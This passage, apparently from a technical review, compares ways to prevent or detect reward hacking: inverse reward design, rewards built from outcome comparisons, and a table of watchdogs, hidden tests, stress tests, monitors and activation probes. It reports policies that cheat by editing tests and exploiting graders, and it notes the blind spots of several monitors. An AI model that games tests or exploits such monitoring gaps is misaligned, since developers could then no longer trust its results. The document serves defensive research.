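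where $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $\xi$ what an agent following $\tilde{r}$ would do in that environment. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In one example, a robot must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgets about lava, which appears only after deployment. A reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, which had no lava, so the robot cannot infer which reward the designer wanted.

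Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The route through lava takes four steps and scores 6 before counting the lava, while a detour takes eight steps and scores 2. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −20, 0 or +20 points. These average to zero, so a robot that maximises its expected score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, because the short route could score as low as −14.

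In simulated grid worlds, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava detector. The task was harder when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Because of this caution, the robot would avoid the unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer in such cases. Their method also assumes fairly simple rewards and requires solving planning problems that become difficult in complex environments.

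The method would help with a goal like CoinRun's, where "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well. It would not help with the boat race if the environment it is given already contains the lagoon, because it would then treat circling there as evidence of what the designers wanted.

Another approach builds a new reward without running the environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have one language model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two discuss the task and write code for a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, selecting the pairs whose answers would reduce uncertainty the most. A person or a language model picks the better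 outcome in each pair, and the method finds feature weights that fit these choices.

The researchers tested this on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. They measured how closely each new reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On an insulin task that put health risks first, a reward that Gemini 3 wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. When Gemini instead used the description to choose between outcomes, the resulting reward scored 0.85. The gain was small in several other settings, and on one traffic task writing the reward directly worked better.

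Extra detail in the description did not reliably help Gemini write rewards. On the same insulin task, a description based on the true reward's code gave 0.21 and no description of the aims gave 0.16, a difference well within the margin of error. Models may therefore be better at judging concrete outcomes than at turning a stated intention into a formula. This supports the outcome-pair test from Knox's earlier work on driving rewards.

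The experiment did not train any policies on the new rewards. Its 500 trajectories came from policies trained on the true reward and may not include the behaviour that would best exploit a flaw in a new one, so a high score does not rule out an exploit. Nobody has yet tested whether people can make sensible choices between invented outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

### The methods side by side

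The performance figures in the table come from different tasks and use different measures.

| Method | Access needed | When it acts | Finds or prevents | Tends to miss | Cost | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog that reads the goal | Code or text of the goal | Before training | Wrong rankings, contradictions | Faults in the trained model | A few model calls | 5 of 13 reported contradictions in the Model Spec confirmed; recall unknown |
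| Watchdog that attacks the grader | A grader it can run, usually a reference solution | Before training | Wrong answers that pass | Exploits the attacker never tries | About $14 for three runs on 49 tasks; repairs cost more | One run found 28 of 35 known hackable tasks |
| Watchdog that audits the model | Conversations with the model | On saved copies or after training | Wrong goals that show in behaviour | Rare or concealed behaviour | Many transcripts and a person's time | Found planted behaviours in 36% of runs with chat alone, 58% with the best tool |
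| Human review | Anything readable | Any stage | Mistaken intent, disputed cases | Subtle flaws, most of a long run | Skilled labour | Named weak tests as the main fault more often than agents did (9.4% against 4.1% of tasks) |
| Hidden tests | Extra tests | After an answer | Answers fitted to visible tests | Shortcuts that pass both sets | Writing and running tests | 7 of 14 confirmed hacks |
| Targeted strong checks | A better grader, control of training | During training | Hacks that the better grader rejects | The better grader's own errors | Strong checks on 20–33% of accepted answers | Hacking fell to near zero on two tasks |
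| Evaluator Stress Test | A grader that can rescore, some human labels | During training | Scores that depend on form | Falsehoods, flattery | 2–4% more computing | 78.4% precision, 81.7% recall in reinforcement learning |
| Monitoring of actions and reasoning | The policy's record | During training or use | Visible cheating | Cheating that leaves no clue in the text | A model call per record | 16.7% missed, 1% false alarms on contest problems |
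| Activation-based detection | Internal states, labelled examples | While the policy writes | Behaviour like the examples | Unfamiliar behaviour | Labels, then 8 ms per check | AUROC of 0.997 on one model's code |
| Inverse reward design | The written reward and its intended environment | During planning | Harm from unfamiliar features | Flaws already present in that environment | Heavy computation, missed opportunities | Less lava entered in grid worlds |
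| Reward built from imagined outcomes | Task description, preferences | Before training | Badly weighted aims | Features nobody included | 1,000–2,000 choices in the tests with simulated preferences | Ranking score up from 0.27 to 0.85 on one task |

Few of these methods can work before a policy exists. Wang and colleagues group detection methods by whether they act during training, during use or afterwards, so their scheme has no category for inspection before training. The watchdogs that read the goal or attack the grader can be used at that stage, as can the method that builds a reward from imagined outcomes.

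The table does not support a ranking, because no experiment here compared goal-reading watchdogs with hidden tests, stress tests or activation-based detection on the same flawed goals. The results of existing comparisons also depend on how the policy cheats. Checking for edited files caught one hack in 14 in *EvilGenie*. But in the data from Jiang and colleagues, 98 percent of the cheating on problems with editable tests involved changing those tests, so the same check would have caught nearly all of it.

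Akter and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,200 language-model answers. Their full set had an F1 score of 0.734, against 0.700 for a hardened judge and 0.651 for activation-based detection. Combining the full set with the hardened judge raised the score to 0.789. These results are evidence about the kinds of gaming in that collection, where format played a large part. The comparison also comes from the developers of the stress test.

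### Which methods to combine

The best-measured example of two methods complementing each other is the stress test paired with the tracker that compares judge scores with human ratings. Each found many cases that the other missed. The stress test can run on any answer the grader can score again, while the tracker needs new human ratings.

Judging by how they work, other pairs of methods look complementary, though nobody has tested them together. Targeted strong checks push a policy away from every hack the strong grader detects, but the policy can still exploit that grader's mistakes. A watchdog could find some of those mistakes by attacking the strong grader before training. Inverse reward design assumes the written reward works in the environment the designers had in mind. An exploit search can test that assumption, while inverse reward design makes the system act cautiously around features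 that no search covered.

Human review works best alongside a method that narrows what people have to read. In Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, a person found the evidence by reading transcripts the auditing agent had scored. A reviewer can also correct the watchdog's account of what the designers intended, which none of the run-time detectors does.

Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones largely duplicate them, as Claude's shortcuts showed. Tests written separately, or comparisons with a reference solution on new inputs, should cover more. Hidden tests also added little to the language-model judge in *EvilGenie*. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter where judging every answer would cost too much. But such a filter would discard failed attempts to cheat, and Jiang and colleagues found those attempts important for training a detector.

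An activation-based detector trained on a judge's labels may repeat the judge's errors, even though it uses entirely different evidence. Likewise, a reward built from a language model's choices can contain the same misreading of the designers' intent as a watchdog based on that model, in which case the watchdog would not flag it. The developer could detect these shared mistakes by having people label some of the examples or make some of the choices.
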